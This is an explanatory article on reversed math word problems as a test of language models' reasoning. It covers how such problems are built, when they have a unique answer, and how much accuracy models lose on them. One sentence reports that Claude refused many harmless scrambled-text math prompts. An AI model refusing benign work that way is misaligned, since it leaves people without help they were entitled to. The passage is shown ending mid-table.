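# Reversed Problems as a Test of Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models

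## What is a reversed problem?

A reversed problem is a mathematics problem made from another one by stating the original answer as a fact and asking for a number that the original problem supplied. The best language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now solve nearly every problem in the usual collections of school mathematics. Researchers use reversed problems to test whether a model's correct answers come from understanding how the quantities are related or from something narrower.

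This example comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make a day? She has 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs to sell, so she makes 9 × $2 = $18 a day.

A second version of the problem gives Janet's takings as $18 and leaves out the price. She sold nine eggs for $18, so each one cost 18 / 9 = $2. *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a large set of altered GSM8K problems, includes this version. A third version gives the takings and the price but leaves out the number of eggs laid. At $2 an egg, Janet must have sold 18 / 2 = 9 eggs, and with the three she ate and the four she baked, the ducks laid 9 + 3 + 4 = 16. The version whose answer is $18 is the *original problem*, the other two are *reversed problems*, and the number each reversed problem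 leaves out (the price in one, the eggs laid in the other) is the *hidden quantity*.

### How models answer, and what they answer

A language model produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, and a sampling rule picks one, usually with some randomness. Repeated runs can therefore give different answers to the same question. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) used this in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* to collect several candidate answers per problem from one model. An answer such as "18" looks the same whether the model calculated it or remembered it.

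A *chain of thought* is the series of reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer. For the duck eggs, it would contain the line "16 − 3 − 4 = 9", and the model can then use the 9 in later steps. Researchers first got models to write these steps by putting a few worked solutions before the question. The model imitated them, as Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*. Newer models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 need no examples. According to Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, developers use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make such models write much longer chains. The steps help, but an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong.

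*Contamination* is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where popular test problems circulate for years, often with solutions. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds new problems out of old ones because a high score on a fixed public test may reflect remembered pairs of problem and answer as well as reasoning.

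Four of these public tests, or benchmarks, come up again and again.

- GSM8K is the work of Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, at OpenAI. It has about 8,500 word problems, 1,319 of them for testing, and a solution takes between two and eight steps.
- SVAMP, from Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, has 1,000 easier problems, at the level of fourth grade or below, with at most two operations each.
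- MATH-500 is a sample from MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus. It dates from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a project that moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into its training set and kept 500, picked at random, for evaluation.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students. The 2024 test set, as *Step-KTO* (2025) describes it, has only 30 problems, so one problem more or less moves a score by over three percentage points.

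Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, describe the best models as close to saturation on GSM8K, MATH and AIME. When a model answers nearly every problem correctly, readers can infer little from its score alone about how it reached those answers. This is a large part of the appeal of altered problems.

### The argument for the test

The case for reversal starts from the claim that a single relation links the quantities in both versions. For the duck eggs it is

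takings = (eggs laid − eggs eaten − eggs baked) × price.

The original problem gives everything on the right and leaves out the value on the left. Each reversed problem gives that value, 18, and leaves out one on the right instead. The facts about Janet, her breakfast and the market stay the same. In *MetaMath*, a project that trained models on reversed questions, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe a mathematical question more generally as only one view of the underlying knowledge.

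The argument also assumes that a solver who understands the relation can work out whichever quantity is missing. This is plausible for Janet's eggs, where the solver divides instead of multiplying and adds instead of subtracting, but it is less obvious in general. Undoing a long chain of steps is arguably a separate skill, and Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fill in the Blank* that even for humans, whether the two directions differ in complexity is a matter of study. The assumption also requires the old answer to determine a single value for the hidden quantity.

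Another claim is that shortcuts, such as a recalled answer or a fixed procedure, help with only one of the two versions. A model that has seen the duck-egg problem before and remembers the answer, 18, can get the original right. But that memory doesn't help with the reversed problems, where 18 is already in the text and the correct answers are 2 and 16. A model might instead have learned to take the numbers in similar stories in order, subtract the second and third from the first, and multiply by the fourth. This works on the original, but in the version with the missing price the numbers are 16, 3, 4 and 18, so it gives (16 − 3 − 4) × 18, or $162 per egg, instead of $2.

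If all of this holds, a model that solves the original problem but fails the reversed version was relying on something narrower than the relation between the quantities. This inference requires both results, because a model that fails the reversed problem could simply be unable to handle egg problems or arithmetic. Passing both does not show that the model relied on the relation, since it may have learned two separate routines, or both versions may have been in its training data.

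Each premise can fail. Some hidden quantities have no unique value, some reversed problems may be harder than the originals, and a model may lose points for reasons unrelated to memory. Later sections test each premise.

### What reversal is not

Reversal is one kind of *perturbation*, a controlled change to a problem made to test whether a model can still solve it. Li and colleagues applied eight perturbations to each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, producing 10,552 altered problems. They used the duck egg problem as their worked example. The table compares the version with the missing price to several of their other versions and to two tasks from elsewhere that also have names like "reverse".

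| Change | The duck-egg problem after the change | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | The takings are $18; the price is missing | $2 |
| New numbers | 20 eggs laid, 5 eaten, 6 baked, $3 each | $27 |
| Paraphrase | The same facts in other words | $18 |
| Distractor | Two eggs go to a pet parrot, but a neighbour replaces them | $18 |
| Deleted fact | The number of eggs laid is missing, and so are the takings | None; the model should point out the gap |
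| Backward spelling | "s'tenaJ skcud yal 61 sgge", and so on | $18 |
| Inventing a question | Only the number 18 | Any question whose answer is 18 |

The most similar test to reversal is changing the numbers. A memorised answer of 18 is then wrong, but the same routine of subtract, subtract, multiply still works and gives 27. When the problem is reversed, neither the memorised answer nor the routine works. Zhao and colleagues took GSM8K problems that models still solved after a template had changed the numbers and surface details, and found that reversing those problems produced many more failures. Some of these failures would probably have appeared in any second test, because models are not perfectly consistent from one run to the next. Still, solving a problem with new numbers doesn't show that a model can solve it with a different unknown.

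Paraphrases and distractors test reading more than mathematics. They leave both the unknown and the answer unchanged. A model can fail because it misreads unfamiliar wording or subtracts an irrelevant quantity, such as the parrot's eggs. These failures are worth knowing about, but they don't show whether the model can use the same relation to solve for a different unknown.

Deleting a needed fact resembles reversal more closely, because both remove a number from the text. But a reversed problem also supplies the original answer, which lets a solver recover the missing number. After a plain deletion the number can't be recovered, so a model that confidently gives a figure has failed. Li and colleagues therefore use deletion to test critical thinking, meaning whether the model points out that the question has no answer.

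Spelling a problem's text backwards doesn't change the mathematics. Golikov and colleagues did this to AIME problems as one of 13 transformations, which also included reversing the order of words or sentences and writing the text in a zigzag on a grid. They told each model the exact decoding rule, so the only added work was to unscramble the text. The strongest models mostly coped, apart from Claude, which refused many of the scrambled prompts. Models with publicly available weights lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average across the transformations. These are failures to decode and keep track of a long text, and they can occur even in a model that can solve the underlying equation.

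Asking a model to invent a question for a given answer is more open-ended than giving it a reversed problem, because many questions can share an answer, while a well-made reversed problem has only one right answer. In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a question whose only answer was 488. It offered "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?", and when they asked it that question, it correctly answered 77. Deb and colleagues class reversed problems as a special case of abduction, which is reasoning from an outcome to a plausible explanation. Balepur and colleagues reply that the reasoning is deduction when only one answer is possible. They seem to be right, because once we know the takings are $18, the price of Janet's eggs follows and there are no rival explanations to weigh.

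Reversed problems can also be confused with the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to recall the fact when asked in the order "B is A". The reversal curse concerns stored facts, and it may or may not be related to how models handle reversed word problems.

### Where the idea came from

Reversed problems entered this field as a source of training data. In 2020 the available collections of word problems were small, and ordinary ways of enlarging them, such as swapping in synonyms, could easily delete a detail that the solution needed. In *RODA*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2020) instead created new problems from the way a student might check an answer. Suppose two cars set out towards each other from cities 660 km apart, at 32 and 34 km/h, and meet after 660 / (32 + 34) = 10 hours. A student can check this answer by multiplying 10 by the combined speed to see whether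 the result is 660. The RODA team turned that check into a new problem, in which the cars meet after 10 hours and the distance is unknown. They argued that such a problem exercises a different formula (distance from time and speed, instead of time from distance and speed), which a paraphrase never does. Adding these problems to the training data improved on the best results at the time on Math23K, a large Chinese collection.

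Reversal became part of a test a few months later, in SVAMP. Patel and colleagues suspected that the solvers of the time relied on surface cues. When they deleted the question from each problem in one popular benchmark and left only the story, the best solver still got 78% of the problems right. They wrote SVAMP by applying nine kinds of variation to 100 seed problems. One kind, which they called "invert operation", is reversal. In one example, a man uses 2 oranges per glass of juice and makes 6 glasses, and the solver has to find how many oranges he uses. In the inverted version, he uses 12 oranges, and the solver has to find how many glasses he makes.

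The best solver did better on SVAMP's inverted problems than on the rest. It scored 43.8% on the whole dataset, but its accuracy was 10.2 points lower when Patel and colleagues removed the 255 problems that involved inversion, alone or with other variations. Those figures imply that it solved roughly 74% of the inverted problems and only about 34% of the others. Patel and colleagues did not find this surprising, since most of the inverted problems were almost indistinguishable from problems in the solver's training data. Twelve oranges at two per glass, for example, is an ordinary division problem, and nothing in its wording marks it as reversed. A problem is reversed only in relation to another problem, so how much difficulty the reversal causes depends on the wording and on the solver's training.

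Over the next two years, researchers turned to checking answers. Weng and colleagues had a model put its own candidate answer back into a problem and try to recover a hidden number, and Jiang and colleagues later simplified the procedure. In September 2023, Yu and colleagues returned to using reversed problems as training data, this time for large language models. They also found that existing models did much worse on reversed questions than on the originals.

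Deb and colleagues studied that gap in October 2023. They blanked out one number in each problem from GSM8K, SVAMP and MultiArith, supplied the original answer, and compared each model's *forward accuracy* (the share of original problems it got right) with its *backward accuracy* (the same for reversed problems). All four models they tested had far lower backward accuracy. They knew of no earlier work that had analysed reversed problems and tried to solve them as a task in their own right. Patel and colleagues had already used inverted problems as test items, but only as one of nine variations, and they had not compared each inverted problem with its original.

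Researchers have since reversed problems harder than grade-school arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues reversed problems from MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. *Constructing Reverse Thinking* uses reversed competition problems, under the name "condition-swap", as training data, which was the first use of reversed problems.

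## How are reversed problems made, and when do they have exactly one answer?

A word problem with a numerical answer works like a function, in the sense that numbers go in and an answer comes out. Write the original problem as

y = f(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ),

where v₁ to vₙ are the numbers in the text and y is the answer. For Janet's ducks, f(16, 3, 4, 2) = 18. To reverse a problem, a researcher states y, replaces one number, vᵢ, with an unknown x, and asks for the x that satisfies

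f(v₁, …, x, …, vₙ) = y.

A reversed problem has at least one solution, the number that the researcher removed, as long as the original answer was right and nothing else in the text has changed. It has exactly one solution only if no other admissible value of x, meaning a value that the story allows, gives the same y. For example, a number of eggs must be whole and can't be negative, while a price can be $1.50.

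The duck-egg problem meets this condition. Each extra egg adds $2 to Janet's earnings, so she earns $18 only if there are 16 eggs. In general, the answer is unique whenever y always rises, or always falls, as the hidden quantity grows. Most grade-school problems probably have a unique answer too, because they are chains of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, which a solver can undo one at a time. The exception is multiplication by zero, which gives zero whatever the starting number was.

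Undoing the steps in this way works only if the hidden quantity appears once in the calculation. Suppose a rectangle is x metres wide and 10 − x metres long, and its area is 21 square metres. Here x appears twice, and the width could be either 3 or 7 metres.

A problem writer can choose arithmetic in which this trouble never arises. *Select and Improve* (2026), a project on how later stages of training affect reasoning, uses problems that contain only the numbers 0 to 10, with sums that wrap round at 11 like the hours on an 11-hour clock. In one problem the solver has to find a number that becomes 3 after adding 3 and then 1. The answer is 10, because 10 + 4 = 14, which wraps round to 3. No other number works, because every starting number leads to a different total. A solver can therefore always undo an addition, which isn't guaranteed in problems about buses and bakeries.

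### When several numbers fit

Rounding can easily leave a reversed problem with more than one answer. Suppose a school takes 130 pupils on buses with 40 seats each. It needs 4 buses, because 130 / 40 = 3.25. If the reversed problem gives the number of buses and hides the number of pupils, any number from 121 to 160 fits. If it hides the number of seats per bus instead, any number from 33 to 43 fits.

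Competition problems often ask for a remainder or a last digit, which causes the same trouble. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, so 7^k ends in 3 for k = 3, 7, 11 and so on. Suppose the original problem asks for the last digit of 7^2023, which is 3. The exponent can't be recovered from that digit alone, because infinitely many exponents give the same one. Asking for the smallest positive k gives a single answer, 3, but that answer would be marked wrong if the answer key still listed 2023.

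Some numbers in a problem have no effect on the answer. Weng and colleagues give the example of Dana, who works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, at $13 an hour. The question is how much she earns at the weekend, and the answer is 13 hours × $13 = $169, however long she works on Friday. A reversed problem that hides the 9 therefore has no single answer.

Deb and colleagues define a reversed problem as one whose blank has a unique value, but one of their sample problems, taken from SVAMP, does not meet this definition. In the original problem, a bus is carrying 28 children, 82 more get on, some get off, and then there are 30. The question is how many more children got on than got off. The answer is 30 − 28 = 2, which does not depend on the 82. The reversed version gives the answer, 2, and replaces the 82 with a blank, so any number from 2 upwards fits.

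They checked 50 random reversed GSM8K problems that their strongest method had got wrong, and found none in which the blank was irrelevant. This is fairly good evidence that such problems are rare in GSM8K, since impossible problems should be more common among the failures than elsewhere. But the check did not cover SVAMP, and the bus problem suggests that they are more likely there. In another SVAMP problem, which Jiang and colleagues use as a sample, Rachel picks 7 apples from each of her 4 trees and 29 apples remain on the trees. The question is how many she picked, so the 29 is also irrelevant.

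A problem with two hidden numbers usually has more than one answer. If Janet makes $18 and the text gives neither the number of eggs laid nor the price per egg, the solver knows only that (eggs laid − 7) × price = 18. Even if the price has to be a whole number of dollars, six combinations fit, from 8 eggs laid and a price of $18 to 25 eggs laid and a price of $1. Partly for this reason, Deb and colleagues hid one number per problem and left problems with more blanks, which would need a check for uniqueness, to future work.

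The wording of a reversed problem can also leave it unclear which values are allowed. In one GSM8K problem, a dozen cookies take two cups of flour, and Carla is making 36 cookies today and 30 tomorrow, so she needs 11 cups. In the reversed version by Li and colleagues, Carla has 11 cups and bakes 36 cookies today, and the question is how many she can bake tomorrow. Today's cookies use 6 cups, and the other 5 are enough for two and a half dozen, or 30. GPT-4 calculated two and a half dozen, but then treated half a dozen as impossible and answered 24. Li and colleagues counted this as an error, which seems fair, since nothing in the text restricts Carla to full dozens. But the original problem shows that she will bake part of a dozen, because she makes 30 cookies tomorrow, and the reversed version leaves that number out.

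### When the text gives the number away

A reversed problem with a unique answer can still be flawed if the solver can fill in the blank without using the original answer. This was true of 10 of the 50 failed problems that Deb and colleagues examined. In one, a mother dresses 3/4 of her octuplets in purple and a blank fraction in blue, so the blank is 1/4. In another, Ian cuts a board into a blank number of pieces, and the next sentence compares "the longer piece" with "the shorter piece", so there must be two.

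Solving such a problem doesn't show that a model can work back from an answer. The rate of 10 in 50 covers only failures, so it doesn't measure how common these problems are in the whole dataset. Deb and colleagues were surprised that their strongest method got any of them wrong. They suggest that the model reasoned poorly, or that their instructions made it look for a link to the supplied answer that it didn't need.

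Zhao and colleagues call this leakage, and found that it often comes from words instead of numbers. In their example, the solver must find how many ways 7 people can sit round a table if no two of the 3 people Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit next to each other. If the 3 is removed, the solver can still recover it by counting the names.

The 7 is a better number to hide. The four other people can sit round the table in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, leaving four gaps. Pierre, Rosa and Thomas can take separate gaps in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, so there are 6 × 24 = 144 seatings. The same calculation gives 12 seatings for six people and 1,440 for eight, so a solver given the 144 can recover the 7. Whether a problem can be reversed may depend entirely on which number the researcher hides.

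### Templates

Researchers have worded reversed problems in four main ways. The table shows how each would end the duck-egg problem with the price hidden.

| Format | End of the problem | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | She sells the rest at $___ each. How much does she make a day? Answer: 18 | Deb and colleagues |
| Fixed sentence | She sells the rest at $x each. How much does she make a day? If the answer to that question is 18, what is x? | Jiang and colleagues |
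| Statement | She sells the rest at $x each. She makes $18 a day. What is x? | Weng and colleagues |
| Full rewrite | She sells the rest at the market and makes $18 a day. How much does each egg cost? | Li and colleagues |

The blank is the easiest to produce. Deb and colleagues split each problem's text at the spaces and picked out every piece that stood for a number, including "$42", "80%", "three", "twice" and "half". They skipped the first number, blanked the second, and dropped any problem without a second number. This converted 1,272 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, all 1,000 in SVAMP and all 600 in MultiArith. In the duck-egg problem the first number is 16, so their rule would hide the three eggs that Janet eats. The solver would have to work out that she sold 18 / 2 = 9 eggs, which leaves 16 − 4 − 9 = 3 for breakfast. The rule ignores whether a number matters, which is why it blanked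 the 82 children on the bus.

Jiang and colleagues replace one number in a problem with x, leave the rest unchanged, and add a fixed sentence that gives the original answer and asks for the "value of unknown variable x". They do this separately for each number. GSM8K problems contain 3.8 numbers on average, so each problem yields about four reversed ones.

They knew that some of these numbers would be superfluous and hard to detect, but this did little harm because they were using reversed problems to choose between a model's candidate answers. A number that can't be recovered from any of the candidates doesn't favour one over another. In a test of accuracy, however, the same number produces a problem that every model is likely to fail.

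The method of Weng and colleagues produces more natural wording. They have a language model combine the question and its answer into a statement, such as "She makes $18 a day", and then ask for x. But the model can change other facts when it rewrites, and the reversed problem may then have no solution. Jiang and colleagues found an example in a problem about a class of 50 students. Ten of the students like baking, five like basketball, and the rest like either video games or music. Twice as many like music as basketball, so 10 like music and 50 − 10 − 5 − 10 = 25 like video games. The rewritten version hid the 50, but it also said that twice as many students like video games as basketball. This implies that 10 students like video games, which contradicts the statement that 25 do, whatever the class size.

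Yu and colleagues used both the fixed sentence and the statement to build GSM8K-Backward, a test set of 1,270 reversed problems. In *Exploring Reversal Mathematical Reasoning Ability for Large Language Models*, Guo, You and colleagues (2024) objected that these questions differ from ordinary GSM8K problems in format and style, which alone could affect a model's score.

A model that fails a templated problem may have been unsure which of two questions to answer. Some evidence for this comes from a plain version of Zhao and colleagues' GSM8K problems, which kept the original question and added another asking for the hidden number. Models gave the original answer about four times as often on these problems as on fully rewritten ones.

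### Rewriting whole problems

Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each problem in full. They showed it two worked examples, told it to hide one number and keep everything else, and asked for both the new problem and the hidden number. They did this for 800 GSM8K problems and 600 medium-difficulty problems from MathQA, a multiple-choice collection that they converted to ordinary questions. Then they had GPT-4 solve each new problem several times. They accepted the problem if GPT-4's answers agreed with one another. Otherwise, they checked it by hand and rewrote it if the hidden number didn't follow from the text.

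One of the two worked examples was wrong. In the original problem, Ann is 9 and her brother is twice her age, so he will be 21 in three years. The reversed version says he will be 27 in three years, which is the answer to the other example, and gives the hidden number, Ann's age, as 9. But if he will be 27 in three years, he is 24 now and Ann is 12.

The check that Guo and colleagues describe could miss such errors because it compares GPT-4's solutions with one another and not with the hidden number. If GPT-4 solved the problem about Ann five times and got 12 each time, the problem would pass even though the answer key listed 9. The finished dataset may not contain many of these errors, since GPT-4 may have followed the instructions and ignored the slip.

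Li and colleagues relied much more on people to make GSM-Plus. They gave GPT-4 a definition of reversal and asked it to rewrite each problem so that it had only one numerical answer. Five people who had passed a qualifying exam then reviewed the drafts, rewrote the faulty ones with as few changes as possible, and checked the answers.

Only 29.76% of the reversed drafts passed this review, compared with 97.49% of the paraphrases. The next lowest pass rate was 75.75%, for drafts that added a step to the calculation. Reversal was one of eight kinds of change, all applied to the same problems, but it accounted for nearly half of the drafts that failed.

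The 70% of reversed drafts that failed review may have had faults other than several possible answers. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4's drafts of all kinds could fail to make the requested change, make other changes too, be invalid, or be much too hard, but they don't give separate counts for reversals. The reviewers' judgement was also imperfect. Reviewers who checked the same drafts agreed about 90% of the time, but most drafts were fine, so they would often have agreed by chance. A measure that corrects for this came to 0.567, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Still, the gap between 30% and 97% is far too wide for careless reviewing to explain. A reversal has to swap the question with one of the facts and leave everything else unchanged, while a paraphrase only has to keep the facts the same.

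### Replacing the reviewers with a model

Human review is slow, and more recent projects use language models to do it. In *CogMath* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), one AI agent hides a key number and another judges whether the problem is still solvable once the original answer is known. If it isn't, the problem is rewritten, up to a set number of times. Zhao and colleagues use a more elaborate pipeline that handles competition problems as well as grade-school ones.

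1. A program finds every number in the problem, including number words up to one hundred, and hides one at random.
2. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, receives the original problem, its answer and the text with the number hidden. It writes an ordinary-looking problem that states the old answer and asks for the hidden number.
3. In a separate prompt, the same model receives only the new problem. It has to report a leak if there is one, report that the problem has no unique answer if it finds several, and otherwise solve it.
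4. A program compares the model's answer with the hidden number. If they match, the problem joins the test set. If they don't, or if the model has reported a fault, the process starts again, up to a set limit.

The instructions for spotting leaks cover stray numbers in the text and other sources, such as diagram code. Competition problems often include this code, and a hidden length may still appear in it as a coordinate.

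The comparison in the last step closes the gap in Guo and colleagues' check. A model that solved the faulty problem about Ann would answer 12, but the hidden number would be 9, so the program would reject the problem. The comparison also rejects many problems in which the hidden number barely matters, such as the 1 in "1 day I went to…", because the model is unlikely to guess it.

Nearly every original problem had an accepted reversal. Zhao and colleagues kept 96 of 100 GSM8K problems, all 100 from MATH-500, and 28 of 30 from each of the two AIME years. They also kept all 1,100 from MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school problems, and 176 of 180 from AgentCoMa, which mixes arithmetic with common sense.

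These rates of 93% to 100% don't measure the same thing as the 29.76%. Li and colleagues' reviewers judged one draft per problem, while Zhao and colleagues used a model as the judge and counted a success if any attempt passed. Retries alone can make a large difference. If each draft had a 30% chance of passing and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten attempts would pass 97% of the time. Gemini-3-Flash is much newer than GPT-4 and probably writes better drafts, but we can't tell how much better from rates that include retries.

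### What a model-based check misses

When the verifier's answer matches the hidden number, this proves that the number can be reached from the text, but not that it is the only one that fits. Suppose the original problem asks for the last digit of 7^3, and the reversed problem says that 7^k ends in 3 and asks for k. A verifier that tries small values first will answer 3, which matches, so the problem enters the test set. Models that answer 7 or 11 are then marked wrong, even though those answers are just as correct.

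Zhao and colleagues tell the verifier to report problems with several answers, which should catch many of them. But this works only if the verifier finds the other answers, and it may stop looking once it has one that works. Using Gemini-3-Flash to both write and verify the problems adds to the risk. If it leaves out a condition that seems obvious when writing a problem, it may well apply the same condition when solving it.

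For simple problems, a program can make a stricter check by calculating the answer for every admissible value of the hidden quantity and counting how many values give y. In the bus problem, it would find 40 numbers of pupils that give y. This check is rarely possible for competition problems, because the hidden quantity may have infinitely many admissible values, or the calculation may itself be the hard part.

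The opposite mistake is to discard a valid problem. If a reversed problem is very hard, the verifier may get it wrong, and the pipeline then treats the problem as faulty. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that human reviewers could recover such problems. They also point out that a mistake in the original benchmark has the same effect, because a verifier that reasons correctly from a wrong answer won't arrive at the hidden number.

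Discarding the reversed problems that a model can't solve makes the remaining set easier. The original problems aren't filtered this way, so comparing the two sets is slightly unfair. A drop in accuracy from the original to the reversed problems may look smaller than it should, or even turn into a gain.

The success rates are high, with only two problems missing from each AIME year, but the retries can hide a good deal of selection. Suppose an AIME problem contains three numbers, and hiding one of them gives a valid reversal that Gemini-3-Flash can't solve. The pipeline rejects that reversal, hides a different number, and accepts the easier problem that results. It then counts the problem as a success, even though it has discarded the hardest reversal. The effect is probably slight for GSM8K, where a strong model can solve almost anything, but it could be considerable for AIME.

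Yu and colleagues filtered their training data in a similar way, keeping a reversed question only when GPT-3.5-Turbo had produced a correct solution to it. This filter suits training, because a model needs correct solutions to learn from, but it favours questions that an older model could already solve. Li and colleagues avoided this bias by having people repair faulty drafts instead of discarding them, so GSM-Plus has a reversed version of every GSM8K test problem, whether or not GPT-4 could solve it.

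## How much accuracy did models lose on reversed grade-school problems?

Almost every model that researchers tested in 2023 and 2024 did worse on reversed grade-school problems than on the originals, but the size of the loss varied between studies. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, it ranged from 15% of the original accuracy in one study to 82% in another. Although all of these models are now out of date, the range shows how much the result depends on how researchers word and run the test.

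### Filling in a blank

Deb and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, Google's PaLM 2, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, which anyone can download. They gave each model eight worked examples before every question, and the model wrote out its reasoning. For the reversed problems, the worked examples were reversed too. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved in the original version and with a blank in place of one number.

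| Problem set | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.8 → 38.6 | 58.4 → 10.8 | 60.5 → 15.2 | 37.0 → 6.8 |
| SVAMP | 90.5 → 43.9 | 79.1 → 20.4 | 73.7 → 11.2 | 70.3 → 20.3 |
| MultiArith | 97.8 → 54.8 | 97.0 → 14.5 | 95.7 → 6.3 | 89.2 → 11.0 |

They ran each test only once, with some randomness in the answers, and took GPT-4's original scores on SVAMP and MultiArith from another project. Neither limitation matters much here, because with at least 600 problems in each set, chance could move a score by a few points, while the losses range from 30 to 89 points.

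The results are strangest on MultiArith, the easiest of the three sets judging by the original scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 97% of the original problems but under 15% of the reversed versions. In one original problem, Lana picks 36 tulips and 37 roses for bouquets but uses only 70 flowers, and the solver has to find how many extra flowers she picked. The answer is 36 + 37 − 70 = 3. The reversed version gives the 3 and hides the 37, so the solver has to work out that Lana picked 70 + 3 = 73 flowers, of which 73 − 36 = 37 were roses.

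The two calculations are equally short, so something other than the arithmetic probably explains why a model would nearly always get the first right and hardly ever get the second right.

### Measuring the loss

On GSM8K, GPT-4 lost 54 percentage points and GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 48. GPT-4 seems to have done worse, but GPT-3.5-Turbo had only 58 points to lose. Li and colleagues allow for this with the *performance drop rate*, which measures the loss as a share of the original accuracy:

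performance drop rate = 1 − (accuracy on altered problems / accuracy on original problems).

The rate is 1 − 38.6 / 92.8, or 58%, for GPT-4 and 1 − 10.8 / 58.4, or 82%, for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so GPT-4 lost a smaller share of its accuracy. The rate is zero if the alteration makes no difference to accuracy, and negative if a solver does better on the altered problems. Li and colleagues' human volunteers had a rate of −2% across all eight alterations, because they solved 96.8% of the originals and 98.8% of the altered versions.

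The drop rate compares two totals, so it doesn't reveal which problems a model lost. Li and colleagues therefore also report the share of pairs solved together, meaning the pairs in which the model solves both the original problem and its altered version:

share of pairs solved together = pairs with both answers right / all pairs.

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 original problems and 60 of their reversed versions. Its drop rate is 1 − 60 / 80 = 25%. If it solved both versions of 50 problems (50% of the pairs), then it solved 30 only in the original version and 10 only in reverse. It therefore failed the reversed versions of 30 of the 80 problems it had solved in the original, or 37.5%. The drop rate is lower because the 10 problems it solved only in reverse offset part of that loss.

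The argument for reversed problems depends on models failing the reversed versions of problems they solved, and the drop rate still gives a minimum for how often this happens. In this example, the model can have solved both versions of at most 60 problems, so it must have failed the reversed version of at least 20 of the 80 it solved, or 25%. The same reasoning works for any pair of scores on matching problems, so GPT-4 must have failed the blanked version of at least 58% of the GSM8K problems it solved.

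Models also solve some altered problems whose originals they failed. Across all eight alterations, GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 73.6% of the original problems and 61.2% of the altered ones, a relative drop of 17%. It solved both versions in 51.4% of pairs. It therefore failed about 30% of the altered versions of problems it had solved, and solved about 37% of the altered versions of problems it had failed. A single answer, right or wrong, is weak evidence of whether a model can solve a problem.

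### Problems in ordinary wording

Two other projects used wording closer to normal sentences than the blank, which is an odd way to ask a question. Yu and colleagues tested their 1,270 reversed GSM8K questions on versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each version had further training in mathematics, using one solution per problem, several correct solutions per problem (a method called RFT), or reinforcement learning (a model called WizardMath). All three had significantly lower accuracy on the reversed questions.

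In one example from Yu and colleagues, James pays $110 for x packs of beef. Each pack weighs 4 pounds, and the beef costs $5.50 a pound. A pack costs 4 × $5.50 = $22, so he bought 110 / 22 = 5 packs. In the wrong answer they quote, the model calculated the $22 price per pack but answered 27.

Guo and colleagues used the problems that GPT-4 had rewritten in full for them. The drop rates in this table follow from their scores.

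| Model | GSM8K | Drop rate | MathQA | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 77.4 → 52.2 | 33% | 63.5 → 44.6 | 30% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.1 → 30.2 | 42% | 42.0 → 29.7 | 29% |
| Llama 2 13B | 25.3 → 10.7 | 58% | 25.6 → 10.3 | 60% |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.7 → 7.0 | 49% | 19.2 → 10.3 | 46% |

These losses are large, but much smaller than those with blanks. The biggest Llama model had the lowest drop rate of the three on both sets, but the middle one lost a larger share than the smallest, so size alone doesn't predict the result. The tests also included two sizes of Flan-T5, an older Google model. The smaller one's accuracy on MathQA was already very low and stayed at 5.8%, the only case in which reversal didn't lower accuracy.

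Guo and colleagues also tested 7-billion-parameter Llama models with the same three kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | GSM8K | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 → 7.0 | 49% |
| One solution per problem | 46.0 → 21.7 | 53% |
| Several solutions per problem (RFT) | 45.3 → 20.8 | 54% |
| WizardMath | 56.7 → 25.9 | 54% |

The extra training raised the original score three- to fourfold and the reversed score by nearly the same factor, so what the models learned from ordinary problems evidently carried over to reversed ones. But the drop rate stayed at about half. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern across their eight alterations combined. Llama 2 70B had a drop rate of 29.4%, while MAmmoTH-70B, a version with extra mathematical training, solved far more problems but had a drop rate of 29.6%.

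### Reversal beside other changes

Li and colleagues ran the widest comparison of the period, with 25 models, and report that all of them lost a notable share of their accuracy when the problems were reversed. GPT-4's drop rate of 8% covers all eight alterations in the study, not just reversal. The narrower "arithmetic variation" category still averages two of them, reversing a problem and adding a step to it.

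They give separate scores for GPT-3.5-Turbo on a random sample of 120 GSM8K problems. These are the results with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, converted from percentages into numbers of problems.

| Version | Solved, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Numbers with more digits | 91 |
| Original | 89 |
| Paraphrase | 87 |
| New numbers of the same length | 84 |
| Decimals and fractions | 80 |
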